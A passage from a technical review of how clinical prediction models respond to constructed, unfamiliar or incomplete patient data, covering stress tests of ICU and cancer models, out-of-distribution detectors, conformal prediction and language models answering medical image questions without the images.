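The team trained several types of model on the Boston stays, 13.2% of which ended in death, and tested three most thoroughly. The first was a logistic regression that reduces each patient's 48 hours to 714 summary figures, such as the average heart rate in the last 12 hours. The second was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), similar to the original Boston model. The third, a channel-wise LSTM, processes each of the 17 variables separately before combining them, and has about 20 times as many parameters. In the vital-sign tests, the team counted a predicted risk above 0.22 as an alert.

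Pias and colleagues constructed 177,507 test cases, nearly all of them from the records of five real patients who had survived and whose vital signs were in the healthy range. To test breathing rate, for example, the team went from the lowest rate in the whole dataset to the highest in steps of one breath per minute. At each step, they replaced the hourly breathing rates in a survivor's record with 48 generated values scattered around that rate and left the rest of the record unchanged.

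The team changed one vital sign in 7,075 cases and two in 42,500. In another 126,950, they changed several at once, up to six: systolic and diastolic blood pressure, glucose, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature. They altered coma scores in a further 970 cases.

The team made the last 12 cases by gradient ascent, starting from the records of three other survivors. The procedure calculates how the model's penalty would change if each value in the record rose slightly, moves the values a small step in the direction that increases the penalty fastest, and repeats. For a survivor, the penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk, so each step raises the predicted risk. In nine of the cases, one vital sign worsens over the 48 hours. In the other three, three vital signs worsen.

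Gradient ascent is good at showing which inputs strongly affect a model's predictions. When the team used it to change several vital signs, it always lowered oxygen saturation and temperature in the last 24 hours, so the LSTM's predictions depend strongly on these. The method is less suited to finding inputs that have no effect. In the model with weights (2, 0), it would change only the first measurement, which wouldn't show that the second has no effect.

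### Which cases set off an alert

| Constructed cases | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign in the critical range | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs in the critical range | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One vital sign worsening | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Three vital signs worsening | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

According to the abstract, the models missed 66% of injuries overall. The main article doesn't show how the team calculated this, but the figure is close to the three models' average miss rates of 67% for cases with one critical vital sign and 60% for cases with several.

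The channel-wise LSTM hardly reacted to most single changes. Its average predicted risk was 0.05 for very fast breathing and between 0.01 and 0.08 for a body temperature below 34 °C. The ordinary LSTM predicted higher risks for both, and its predicted risk also rose when systolic blood pressure (the upper reading) was too high or too low. It did not detect abnormal diastolic pressure (the lower reading), low oxygen, slow breathing, high temperature or abnormal glucose.

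For any one vital sign, logistic regression could detect values that were too high or too low, but not both, because its score can only rise or only fall as a value increases. It did worst when several vital signs were abnormal. When all six were critically high, it always predicted a lower risk than for the healthy original. Thirteen of the 17 variables, including temperature, had negative weights, so a higher temperature lowered the predicted risk.

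The 12 worsening cases are weak evidence for comparing the models because the team used the LSTM to generate them, with a procedure that moves a patient towards the LSTM's own threshold. Where the LSTM did raise an alert, its average predicted risk was 0.22 or 0.23, so its score depended largely on where the procedure stopped.

The training data contain few values in the critical ranges, so Pias and colleagues tried three ways to make deaths count for more in training. Two create artificial deaths from existing ones, and the third gives real deaths more weight. None helped much, and some models became worse at recognising fast breathing or large tumours. Such methods can't supply values missing from the original deaths. For example, if no patient in the data died with a breathing rate of 4, combining those patients' data won't produce a death with that rate.

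A transformer was more responsive than the LSTM. Its predicted risk rose for fast breathing, low temperature, and both high and low systolic blood pressure, but not for slow breathing or high temperature. When the team trained it on eICU data instead, its predictions fluctuated a lot. Random forests responded to most vital signs but not to very fast breathing, while boosted trees hardly responded at all. In both types of tree model, predictions stop changing once a vital sign passes the model's last cutoff.

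### Outcomes that nobody observed

A constructed patient has no real outcome, so someone has to decide whether to label the case a death. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the cases. The team inferred the other 177,489 labels from published ranges for healthy vital signs, and labelled a case a death if its vital signs stayed in the critical range.

Real patients with abnormal vital signs often survive. *Prognosis and Risk Factors for Deterioration in Patients* followed patients in a medical emergency department. The 30-day mortality was 5.7% among those with one vital sign that deteriorated in the first 24 hours, 12.1% among those with two, and 15.2% among those with three or more. A well-calibrated model would give all three groups an average risk below 0.22, which the scoring used in the constructed tests would count as a failure to recognise these patients.

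The constructed patients stay in the critical range for up to two days, so their risk might be much higher. In *Abnormal vital signs are strong predictors for intensive care unit admission*, emergency patients in the worst category of vital signs had 20 times the odds of dying in hospital of those in the best. If 1% of the best group died, about 17% of the worst group would die. *Factors associated with in-hospital mortality of patients* covers an intensive-care unit in Malawi where 45% of patients died. Patients there with a severely abnormal vital sign on admission had 2.5 times the odds of dying of the other patients, which works out to death rates of about 53% and 31%. Abnormal vital signs are a reason to predict a higher risk, but how much higher depends on the patients and the hospital.

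The cases with one abnormal vital sign may not be physiologically possible either. Someone who took four breaths a minute for 48 hours without a ventilator would build up carbon dioxide, and their blood would become more acidic and carry less oxygen. The constructed record combines this slow breathing with the survivor's healthy pH and oxygen saturation. A doctor who saw the record would probably check the sensor first. The record is an extreme version of patient B, and nobody knows the correct risk for such a patient.

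Pias and colleagues measured how unusual their cases were with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the values in one dataset have to move to match those in another. The distance from the original data was 33.4 for the cases with several abnormal vital signs and 12.4 for an ordinary test set. But the team calculated it for each variable separately and averaged the results, so it doesn't measure how values combine. Shuffling the second measurements among a set of patients would create many patients like B without changing this distance.

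The coma scale grades eye opening up to 4, movement up to 6 and speech up to 5. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of 0.01 for a patient who opens their eyes and speaks normally but doesn't move at all. It predicted 0.58 for a patient with the same eye and speech scores but a slightly better movement score of 3. The team classed both as moderate injuries and considered the 0.01 much too low.

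A low predicted risk may be right for a patient who speaks normally but has a low movement score. Cevik, Alao and colleagues (2022) note in *Those who speak survive* that a limb or spinal injury can lower the movement score, and 99.8% of the trauma patients in their study who spoke normally survived. This is weak support, because only 11 of all 2,548 patients died. Even if the low risk is right, it is hard to see why the patient who moves a little more should have 58 times the risk, and this inconsistency is a stronger finding than either number alone.

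A label of death is more reasonable for very low scores, but still uncertain. In *Psychometric analysis of the Glasgow Coma Scale and its sub-scale scores*, between 57% and 72% of trauma patients with the lowest possible score died, depending on which part of the body was most badly injured. The paper also warns against attaching precise death rates to individual total scores.

Five patients are too few to show how often these failures occur. The study's error bars come from retraining the models, so they don't show how results would differ with other patients. The 66% also depends on how many cases of each kind the team chose to make and how it averaged them. Virginia Tech's press release *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* claimed that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed if the models were used. The study can't support this, because the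 constructed cases are not a sample of hospital patients. The study also gives no corresponding rate of false alarms, which matters because a model that raised an alert for everyone would have scored 100% on the critical cases.

Other findings show defects in the trained models whatever the correct risks are, so they don't depend on the labels. Logistic regression predicted a lower risk when six vital signs became critically high, the LSTM's predictions barely changed with glucose, and the channel-wise LSTM predicted very different risks for similar coma scores.

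### The cancer tests

The team repeated the experiment with models that predict five-year survival from a US cancer registry. The breast cancer data covered 248,751 patients, 12.7% of whom died within five years. A small neural network raised no alerts for tumour size alone, however large the tumour. It raised alerts for 74.4% of constructed cases in the highest category of affected lymph nodes, but for none in the two categories below. When tumour size, lymph nodes and grade (how aggressive the cells look) were all at their worst, it raised alerts for 90% of cases made from survivors and 98.9% of those made from patients who had died.

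The tumour sizes increased in even steps up to 986 mm, the maximum in the registry data. About four in five of the size cases therefore had a breast tumour more than 20 cm across.

The labels for grade are even less convincing. The team treated grades 2 to 4 as signs of low survival and criticised the network for raising alerts in only 7.4% of grade 3 cases and 6.7% of grade 4 cases made from survivors. But the article's own registry figures show that 81% of real patients with grade 3 cancer survived, as did 79% of those with grade 4. The team made the test cases by setting every patient's grade to the same value. Around 30% of survivors already had grade 3, so their labels would have changed from survival to death even though their records stayed the same.

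For lung cancer, the network raised alerts in 80.1% of the tumour-size cases and 92.9% of the lymph-node cases. These rates are much higher, but 84% of the lung patients in the registry died, so a model that predicted death for nearly everyone would also raise alerts in most of these cases.

### Gaps filled with normal values

The intensive-care models may have responded so weakly partly because of how developers fill in missing data. Like the original Boston model, the two LSTMs received a normal value for anything nobody had measured. Suppose the death rate is 5% among patients with a measured normal glucose, and 15% among both those with an abnormal glucose and those whose glucose nobody measured. If there are as many unmeasured patients as measured normal ones, filling in normal values raises the death rate at "normal" to 10%. The difference in death rates between normal and abnormal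 glucose then shrinks from ten percentage points to five. The LSTMs also received flags for missing values, which could prevent this, but Pias and colleagues did not test whether they did.

*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer example, from data on pneumonia deaths. Heart rate was missing for 91% of patients, apparently because staff recorded it only when it was abnormal, and the missing values were entered as zero. The dataset had no heart rates between 38 and 125 beats per minute. The team fitted an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate score for each variable, so the effect of heart rate on risk can be plotted. The score was −0.04 for a heart rate of zero and +0.22 for any heart rate from 38 to 125. The model would therefore give a patient with a measured heart rate of 80 about 30% higher odds of death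 than the same patient with no measurement.

The predictions may be accurate as long as staff never record normal heart rates. If a hospital connects its monitors to the record system, normal heart rates will be recorded too, and the model will rate the healthiest patients as sicker than before. Previous users of the data had not noticed the problem. Chen and colleagues corrected it by editing the curve so that normal heart rates got about the same score as missing ones. A developer can look for such errors in any model by constructing patients with every possible heart rate and plotting the predictions.

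### Responsiveness and robustness

A robust model's predictions don't change much when small errors enter the data, such as a heart rate of 81 instead of 80. Pias and colleagues use "responsiveness" for the opposite requirement, that predictions should change when a patient's condition changes substantially. The two can conflict. One common way to make a model robust is to limit how fast its output can change:

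|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here f is the predicted risk, x and x′ are two versions of a patient, and L is the limit. If L is 0.01 per breath per minute, a fall in breathing rate from 16 to 4 can't raise the risk by more than 12 percentage points. A model that gives everyone a risk of 13% has an L of 0, which makes it perfectly robust, but it is useless because it can't tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

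A test can check whether a model responds to a change in a patient's data without assuming that the patient died. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 166,731 versions of 1,001 intensive-care notes, each with one detail changed. If a heart rate goes from 89 to 120, the predicted risk of death should rise, and the test checks only whether it moves in the right direction. An expected direction is easier to defend than an assumed outcome, and using 1,001 patients is far better than using five. But a rise from 1% to 1.1% counts as correct, so a developer should also look at the size of the change. Some of the altered notes may also be implausible, because the other details stay the same.

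A generator could make the rest of the record match. *InterGenEHR+* (2026) describes one that keeps the values a clinician specifies and generates the others. A developer could specify 4 breaths per minute and let the generator fill in the oxygen and pH. But the paper's test took the specified values from real patients' records, so the results don't show whether the generator would produce plausible values for a patient unlike any of them.

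Developers can also train on constructed patients. *Cardiac mortality prediction in patients undergoing PCI* (2025) studies people whose narrowed heart arteries doctors have widened with a balloon or stent. It uses 200 constructed critically ill patients as a test and adds similar cases to the training data. A model trained this way may do well on such a test simply because it has learned the rule that produced the cases, so testing it on real critically ill patients is a stronger check.

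A hospital may not need a better model to catch obvious emergencies. Pias and colleagues suggest applying simple medical rules first, so that a breathing rate of 4 breaths per minute triggers an alarm whatever the model predicts. They caution that writing such rules for vital signs that change over time can take a lot of work.

### An emergency department under strain

Patients can also stay the same while the hospital around them changes. In *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models*, Delos Reyes, Capurro and Geard (2026) simulated an emergency department during a mass-casualty incident, such as an earthquake. They trained a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a neural network on records from the Boston hospital's emergency department. When a patient arrives, each model predicts whether they will stay longer than four hours, using facts such as their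 age, vital signs and main complaint.

The simulation draws patients from the real test set and gives each one the sequence of treatments and tests in their record, with the estimated waiting times removed. Patients wait whenever the bed, clinician or scanner they need is in use, so their length of stay results from the simulation instead of an assigned label. Under normal conditions, the median stay was 5.81 hours, compared with 5.85 in the real data.

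The team then simulated four days with more arrivals, fewer clinicians or slower laboratory tests, and ran each version 1,000 times. This table gives the results for the normal department and the most severe version of each change:

| Conditions | Patients staying over four hours | Missed per 100 visits, random forest | Missed per 100 visits, boosted trees | Missed per 100 visits, neural network |
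|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75% | 6.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| 20% more arrivals | 87% | 11.2 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| 20% fewer clinicians | 88% | 10.6 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Laboratory tests 20 minutes slower | 89% | 10.7 | 7.2 | 8.1 |

A missed patient here is one who stayed over four hours when the model predicted a shorter stay, not one whose illness went unrecognised. With 20% more arrivals, the random forest missed 4.6 more patients per 100. About a quarter of that increase would have occurred even if the model had correctly predicted the same share of long stays as before, because there were more long stays. Most of the other additional misses were patients who would normally have left within four hours.

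This is a concept shift, since the same patient now has a different outcome. The models receive no information about crowding or staffing, so they make the same prediction for a patient on a quiet day as during a disaster. Monitoring the predictions, as Subasri and colleagues did in Toronto, would therefore not reveal the change. Delos Reyes and colleagues suggest also giving models information about the state of the department.

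The missed-patient counts are low partly because the models predict a long stay for most people. Judging from the published figures, they did so for about 85 to 90 of every 100 patients under normal conditions. This leaves few patients to miss but makes the prediction less useful for deciding whom to prioritise. The simulated incidents are also mild. The team changed one condition at a time, by at most 20% or 20 minutes, and kept the usual mix of patients, whereas an earthquake would bring in many people with crush injuries and fractures.

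## Whether a model can recognise an unfamiliar patient

Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to identify patients like B before anyone relies on the prediction. They give each patient a score, and the hospital flags those above a threshold. Fang and colleagues proved that no detector can work for every kind of unfamiliar patient, so it matters which kinds existing detectors catch.

### Two families of detector

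Some detectors use the uncertainty in the model's own predictions. The simplest measures confidence by the probability of the more likely outcome, so a predicted risk of 2% or 98% counts as confident and one of 50% as uncertain. Another method compares predictions from several retrained versions of the model, called an ensemble, as a hospital could also do to check for underspecification. It flags a patient if the predictions vary more, for example in standard deviation, than they do for, say, 95% of ordinary patients.

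The three models with weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) form a small ensemble. For patient B, their predictions of 50%, 98% and 2% have a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. For a patient with exactly average values, (0, 0), all three predict 50%, so the standard deviation is 0. Another common measure of disagreement is

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

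Entropy is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a risk of 50%. The average prediction is 50% for both patients, so its entropy is 1 bit in each case. The formula gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the average patient and 1 − 0.43 = 0.57 bits for B.

Training many networks takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network and switches off some of its units at random each time it makes a prediction. A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each weight and draws new weights for each prediction.

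The other family of detectors ignores the prediction and models the patients' data. The Mahalanobis distance belongs to this family, and so does the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data:

1. The developers train it to reduce each patient's values to a few numbers and then rebuild the values from those numbers.
2. A new patient's values go through the same process.
3. The software adds up the squared differences between the original and rebuilt values. This sum is the reconstruction error.
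4. It flags the patient if the error is larger than for nearly all ordinary patients.

An autoencoder could reduce two closely correlated measurements to their average and rebuild both from it. It would rebuild patient A's (2, 2) perfectly but turn patient B's (2, −2) into (0, 0), a squared error of 8, compared with an average of 0.1 among training patients. However, it would also rebuild (10, 10) perfectly, although no training patient has values near those. And if B's second value were missing and imputed as 1.8, the error would be only 0.02.

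Density estimators avoid the problem with (10, 10) because they estimate how common each combination of values is. Probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA) assumes the patients form a single oval cloud. A normalising flow can fit more complicated shapes by learning a series of transformations that turn the data into a normal distribution.

### Withheld patients and absurd values

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested both families on intensive-care patients, using the 21,139 Boston stays and 38,072 stays from the eICU database. It reduced 14 variables from the first 48 hours to 588 summary figures. All but one of the models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85.

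The AUROC can also measure how well a detector works. It is then the chance that a random unfamiliar patient gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

In the first test, the team multiplied one of the 588 figures by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this with 100 different figures. A good detector's AUROC should approach 1 as the values become more extreme. For most detectors based on the model's own uncertainty, it instead fell well below 0.5 because the models became more confident. The theorem by Hein and colleagues would lead one to expect this of ReLU networks.

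Two of the four exceptions were the autoencoder and PPCA, which don't use the predictions at all. The third was an anchored ensemble, which keeps its networks different by pulling each towards its own random set of weights. The fourth was Bayes-by-Backprop, a way of training Bayesian networks, but its AUROC for predicting death was only 0.63 in Boston and 0.61 on eICU. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its predictions varied because it fitted the data poorly.

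In the second test, the researchers withheld a group of patients from training and checked whether the detectors flagged it. The groups included women, Black patients, emergency admissions and people with epilepsy or kidney failure. The detectors reliably flagged only newborns, who came from the Boston database. Even the autoencoder and PPCA failed on the other groups.

The flag would have been useful for newborns, because the models predicted their deaths no better than guessing (AUROC 0.34 to 0.52), but a hospital can tell a newborn from an adult without a detector.

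The other failures are harder to interpret because sex, ethnicity and age were not among the 14 variables. If a woman's blood pressure and temperature resemble those of many men in the training data, her readings are familiar, and a detector that gives her a low score is working correctly. The prediction could still be wrong if women with those readings have a different risk than men, but no detector could detect that difference from the readings.

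### Later tests

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) recommend detectors that model the data, and propose testing them on patients who should not get a prediction. Their example is a model that predicts whether patients about to leave intensive care in Amsterdam will die or have to return. A normalising flow almost perfectly detected patients who were still four or five days from discharge. It also separated covid-19 patients from the others with an AUROC above 0.90, while an autoencoder and PPCA scored above 0.70.

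These results are much better than those from 2020, partly because the groups differ more in how ill they are. A hospital could exclude many of them with a simple rule, since staff know who is on a ventilator. A new disease is the more important test, because nobody can write a rule for it in advance.

The flow did less well in a larger comparison. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, compared seven detectors that model the data and 17 that rely on a trained prediction model. They used 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV. The table shows AUROCs for some of the detectors when MIMIC-IV supplied the familiar patients:

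| Detector | Patients from eICU | Patients from other intensive-care units | Patients aged 70 or under | One value × 10 | One value × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Normalising flow | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance inside a residual network | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Highest probability, standard network | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
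| Highest probability, transformer | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

As in 2020, the standard network became more confident as the values grew. The transformer didn't, though a small example in the paper shows that its confidence can also rise far from the training data in some directions. The Mahalanobis distance also relied on a prediction model, but it worked much better than the highest probability. It measures how far a patient lies from the training patients in the network's internal representation, and doesn't use the final probability.

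No detector did much better than guessing on patients of a different age, with AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.57 across both databases. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the age groups may overlap too much. Overlap can't explain the results for values multiplied by 10, because most of those values are clearly wrong. The detectors were most successful with values multiplied by 1,000, which a simple range check would usually catch too.

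The benchmark excluded every patient who lacked a value the models needed, so it doesn't show how the detectors would perform when missing values are left blank or imputed.

Newer detectors have not changed this much. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt et al., 2025) uses a network whose connections are adjustable curves. Training changes each curve only near the values that occur in the data, so the detector compares the trained network with an untrained copy. If the two respond to a patient in nearly the same way, the patient is probably unfamiliar.

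Each curve takes a single input, so the basic version can miss unusual combinations of values. The team therefore divides the training data into groups and trains a network on each. If one network were trained on patients whose values are both high and another on patients whose values are both low, B would be unusual for both networks.

On the eICU tests from the 2023 benchmark, this detector had an AUROC of 0.61 for patients of a different ethnicity and 0.505 for those of a different age. When values were multiplied by 10, it scored 0.65, higher than the other detectors in the paper's main tables, which include only detectors attached to a prediction model. In the benchmark, an older method that compares the density of data around a patient with the density around that patient's nearest neighbours had scored 0.84 on the same test.

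Bayesian neural networks have improved too. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) trained models on adults in intensive care and used 5,357 newborns as the unfamiliar group. An ensemble of five networks separated newborns from adults with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.77 for a standard Bayesian neural network and 0.80 for the paper's new version. Newborns were the easiest group to recognise in 2020, so this is modest progress. The new version was also worse than the ensemble at predicting which adults would die (0.895 against 0.929).

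Medical images show a similar pattern. The detector in *MARVEL* (2026) had AUROCs above 0.99 on images very different from the training data, but below 0.85 on images from classes, such as diseases, that were left out of training (open-set detection).

### Familiar patients at an unfamiliar hospital

A detector can also be too sensitive. When a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere, the training data doesn't include any of its patients. If it measures blood pressure more often, or uses a different laboratory, even its ordinary patients may look unfamiliar.

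Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, measured this effect on data tables that were not specifically clinical. They tested whether detectors could pick out cases from an unknown class, such as a new type of product. When the ordinary cases came from new sources instead of familiar ones, the AUROC of all eight detectors fell by 0.05 to 0.16. On one table, the model's typical confidence was 0.98 for ordinary cases from familiar sources, 0.76 for the unknown class and 0.51 for ordinary cases from new sources, so a detector that flags low confidence would have tended to flag the ordinary cases from new sources before the unknown class.

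Their solution is to leave some sources out of the reference data, score the cases from those sources against the rest, and use the scores as the standard for an ordinary case from a new source. A developer with data from many hospitals could do the same by leaving out one hospital at a time. The developer would need to know which hospital each patient came from, but would not need examples of unfamiliar patients.

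### Whether distance predicts error

A flag is useful mainly if the model makes larger errors on flagged patients. Ulmer and colleagues' results show that models don't always do so. The Boston and eICU patients hardly overlapped when the team plotted them together, and the autoencoder and PPCA were the best at telling them apart. Yet most models trained on one database predicted deaths in the other with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.91, at least as high as on patients from the database they were trained on. One possible reason is that the 588 figures included how often staff took each measurement, which can identify a hospital without much affecting how the model ranks its patients.

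By contrast, the detectors barely distinguished emergency admissions from familiar patients, but most models' AUROC for predicting deaths among these admissions was only 0.71 to 0.75. Emergency patients made up 87% of the training data, so withholding them also left the models with far fewer patients to learn from, which may explain some of the fall.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, directly examined how a model's error relates to a patient's distance from the development data. They used Netherlands Heart Registration data on 10,693 patients at five hospitals who had a new aortic valve inserted through a catheter. Of these patients, 3.3% died within 30 days. For each hospital in turn, the team trained a logistic regression on data from the other four and tested it on the one left out. They used an autoencoder's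 reconstruction error to measure each outside patient's distance from the development data.

The researchers then sorted the outside patients into ten equal groups by distance. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Error tended to rise with distance at all five hospitals, most clearly at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4. At Hospital 4 it rose gradually through the first nine groups and jumped in the tenth.

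They also set a threshold at the distance that 10% of development patients exceed. At every hospital, error was markedly higher among patients above this threshold. These patients made up a substantial share of the total at Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, and a fairly small share at Hospitals 2 and 3.

This is the best evidence here that distance can predict error, but the Brier score exaggerates the relation if distant patients are more likely to die. Even perfect predictions have an average Brier score of 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029 for patients with a true 3% risk of death, and 0.09 for patients with a 10% risk. The paper also reports a difference in AUROC between patients above and below the threshold, which the death rate alone would not produce. However, each hospital had only 1,672 to 2,672 patients, so each of the ten groups had about five to eight deaths on average.

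Measuring how far patients are from the development data can't reveal every difference between hospitals, as Hospital 5 shows. The team gave more weight to outside patients who resembled the development data. This largely or completely removed the difference between internal and external results at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, but a clear difference remained at Hospital 5. Its death rate was 2.8% after weighting, compared with 3.4% in the development data, so patients with similar recorded values may have had a lower risk there, which would be a concept shift.

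### False alarms when unfamiliar patients are rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are unfamiliar. With a threshold that 10% of familiar patients exceed, like the one in the Dutch study, a hospital would get 990 false alarms however good the detector is. A stricter threshold that only 1% exceed would reduce this to 99, but the detector would also catch fewer of the unfamiliar patients. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the results would be:

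| Detector's AUROC | Unfamiliar patients caught, with 990 false alarms | Unfamiliar patients caught, with 99 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 15 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| 0.80 | 46 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| 0.965 | 90 of 100 | 59 of 100 |

The first AUROC is roughly the best in the 2023 benchmark for detecting patients of a different age, and the second is roughly the best for detecting patients from other intensive-care units. The third is the autoencoder's score for telling MIMIC-IV patients from eICU patients. Even with the autoencoder, about 92% of flags at the looser threshold would be false alarms.

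A false alarm can still be useful. If error rises gradually with distance, as it seemed to in the Dutch study, predictions will also be less accurate for some familiar patients just above the threshold. But a hospital looking for the 100 unfamiliar patients would have to check 1,080 flagged patients and would still miss ten of the unfamiliar ones.

Testing groups of patients instead of individuals makes it easier to detect a change in the patient mix, but it can also cause false alarms. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested batches of ordinary data against a model of the training distribution. As the batches grew, false alarms rose above the intended rate for every method, because the tests began to detect small flaws in the model. On one dataset with batches of 1,000, a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy, the measure used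 in the Toronto hospitals, raised an alarm for every ordinary batch, and the best method did so for 35% of them.

### Withholding a prediction

The simplest response when a patient is flagged is for the model to make no prediction. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest this for Hospitals 2 and 3, where it would affect few patients. They would prefer to adapt the model at Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, because a large share of patients there are above the threshold.

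A model that withholds predictions for unfamiliar patients can leave out those who most need a warning. Zadorozhny and colleagues caution that a detector may flag patients with a rare outcome because the training data contain few of them. For a model that predicts death, the patients with the rare outcome are those who die. A hospital should therefore check how many of the patients with withheld predictions went on to die. It also has to show clearly when a prediction has been withheld, since staff could mistake the absence of an alert for a low risk.

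Deferring a case to a clinician helps only if clinicians do better than the model on these patients. Suppose a hospital defers 1,000 flagged patients and the model would have been wrong about 300 of them. If clinicians are wrong about 200, deferral reduces errors by 100, but if they are wrong about 350, it adds 50. Clinicians and the model have to be compared on flagged patients, because clinicians may also find unusual patients harder to judge.

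A third option is to get more information. A language model can generate a request for it, but with a fixed-input model, the surrounding software has to make the request. A detector that receives only imputed values would not trigger this request for a patient like B, so the software would have to respond directly to the missing data.

### Prediction sets

A system can give a set of possible outcomes, larger when the model is less certain, instead of withholding its prediction. Conformal prediction builds such sets from any model's predictions. It needs a calibration set of past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows and whose data was not used in training.

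Suppose there are 99 calibration patients and the hospital wants the sets to contain the right outcome 90% of the time. For each patient, the software calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what happened. A patient who died after a predicted risk of death of 80% scores 0.2, and one who survived with the same predicted risk scores 0.8. The software then takes the 90th smallest score, say 0.7. For a new patient, the set includes every outcome that would score 0.7 or less, meaning those the model gives a probability of at least 30%.

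A new patient with a predicted 2% risk of death gets the set "survives", and one with a 98% risk gets "dies". At 40%, both outcomes are likely enough to be included, so the set doesn't help the hospital choose between them. The hospital could treat this as a reason to defer.

The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true outcome) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted error rate, here 10%. The new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model can be poor and the data can have any distribution. The only requirement is that the new patient and the calibration patients are exchangeable, meaning that they are as likely to have come in one order as in any other.

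The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients. In the Boston data, where 13.2% of stays ended in death, the sets could meet it by containing the right outcome for every survivor but only 24% of those who died. Wu and colleagues mention a variant, Mondrian conformal prediction, that calibrates separately for each group. A hospital can use it for survivors and deaths, or for any other group with enough calibration patients.

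Moving to a new hospital breaks exchangeability. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right answer for 95% of younger patients and 80% of older ones. If two thirds of the calibration patients are younger, the average is 90%. At a hospital where four in five patients are older, it falls to 83%, even though the risk for any given patient hasn't changed.

For an individual unfamiliar patient, the error can be much larger. The model with weights (2, 0) gives B a risk of 98%, so B's set contains only "dies". If the correct weights are (1, 1), B's true risk is 50% and the set is wrong half the time. B's set would still be identical to the set for A, for whom predicting death is nearly always right.

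Under covariate shift, the new hospital can restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration patient according to how much more common such patients are there than in the calibration data. The new patient is weighted the same way, and if that weight is large enough compared with the others, the set includes every outcome. This would be the right answer for B, but the hospital would first have to estimate B's weight, and the calibration data contain no patients like B.

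## Language models given incomplete or altered cases

The detectors in the previous section compare a patient with the data a model learned from, but this comparison is barely possible for a language model. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of text, including much of the public web, and is then trained further to answer questions as an assistant. Companies rarely publish the training text, and even with a copy it would be unclear what to measure. The similarity between texts is a poor guide to how unfamiliar a patient is, because doctors can describe the same patient in many ways, and two notes that differ only by the word "no" before "chest pain" describe very different patients.

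Gaps are also harder to see in text. The Boston model had a mask that marked every missing value, but a written case has no empty fields. If a note doesn't mention fever, the patient may not have had one, or perhaps nobody asked.

Researchers take cases with known answers, then delete facts, remove images or replace the right answer to see whether the model's response changes as it should. They can do this without access to the training data, but the alteration must actually make the question unanswerable or change its answer, which can be difficult to ensure.

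### Questions without their images

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case with a medical image, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. The team works at Microsoft Research, and *Nature Medicine* has since published a version of the study. The questions come from two collections named after medical journals, JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The team also picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. For five of the models, the 2025 version gives these accuracies with the image and then without it:

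| Model | JAMA | NEJM | NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% → 78.4% | 75.9% → 66.5% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, scored below 40% on both collections even with the images.

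Clinicians who reviewed the collections found that the text alone is enough to answer most JAMA questions, so the small losses there are not a fault in the models. The last column is more revealing, because guessing among five options would give 20%. If GPT-5 identified the answers to some of these questions without the image and guessed the rest, it must have identified about 22% of the answers.

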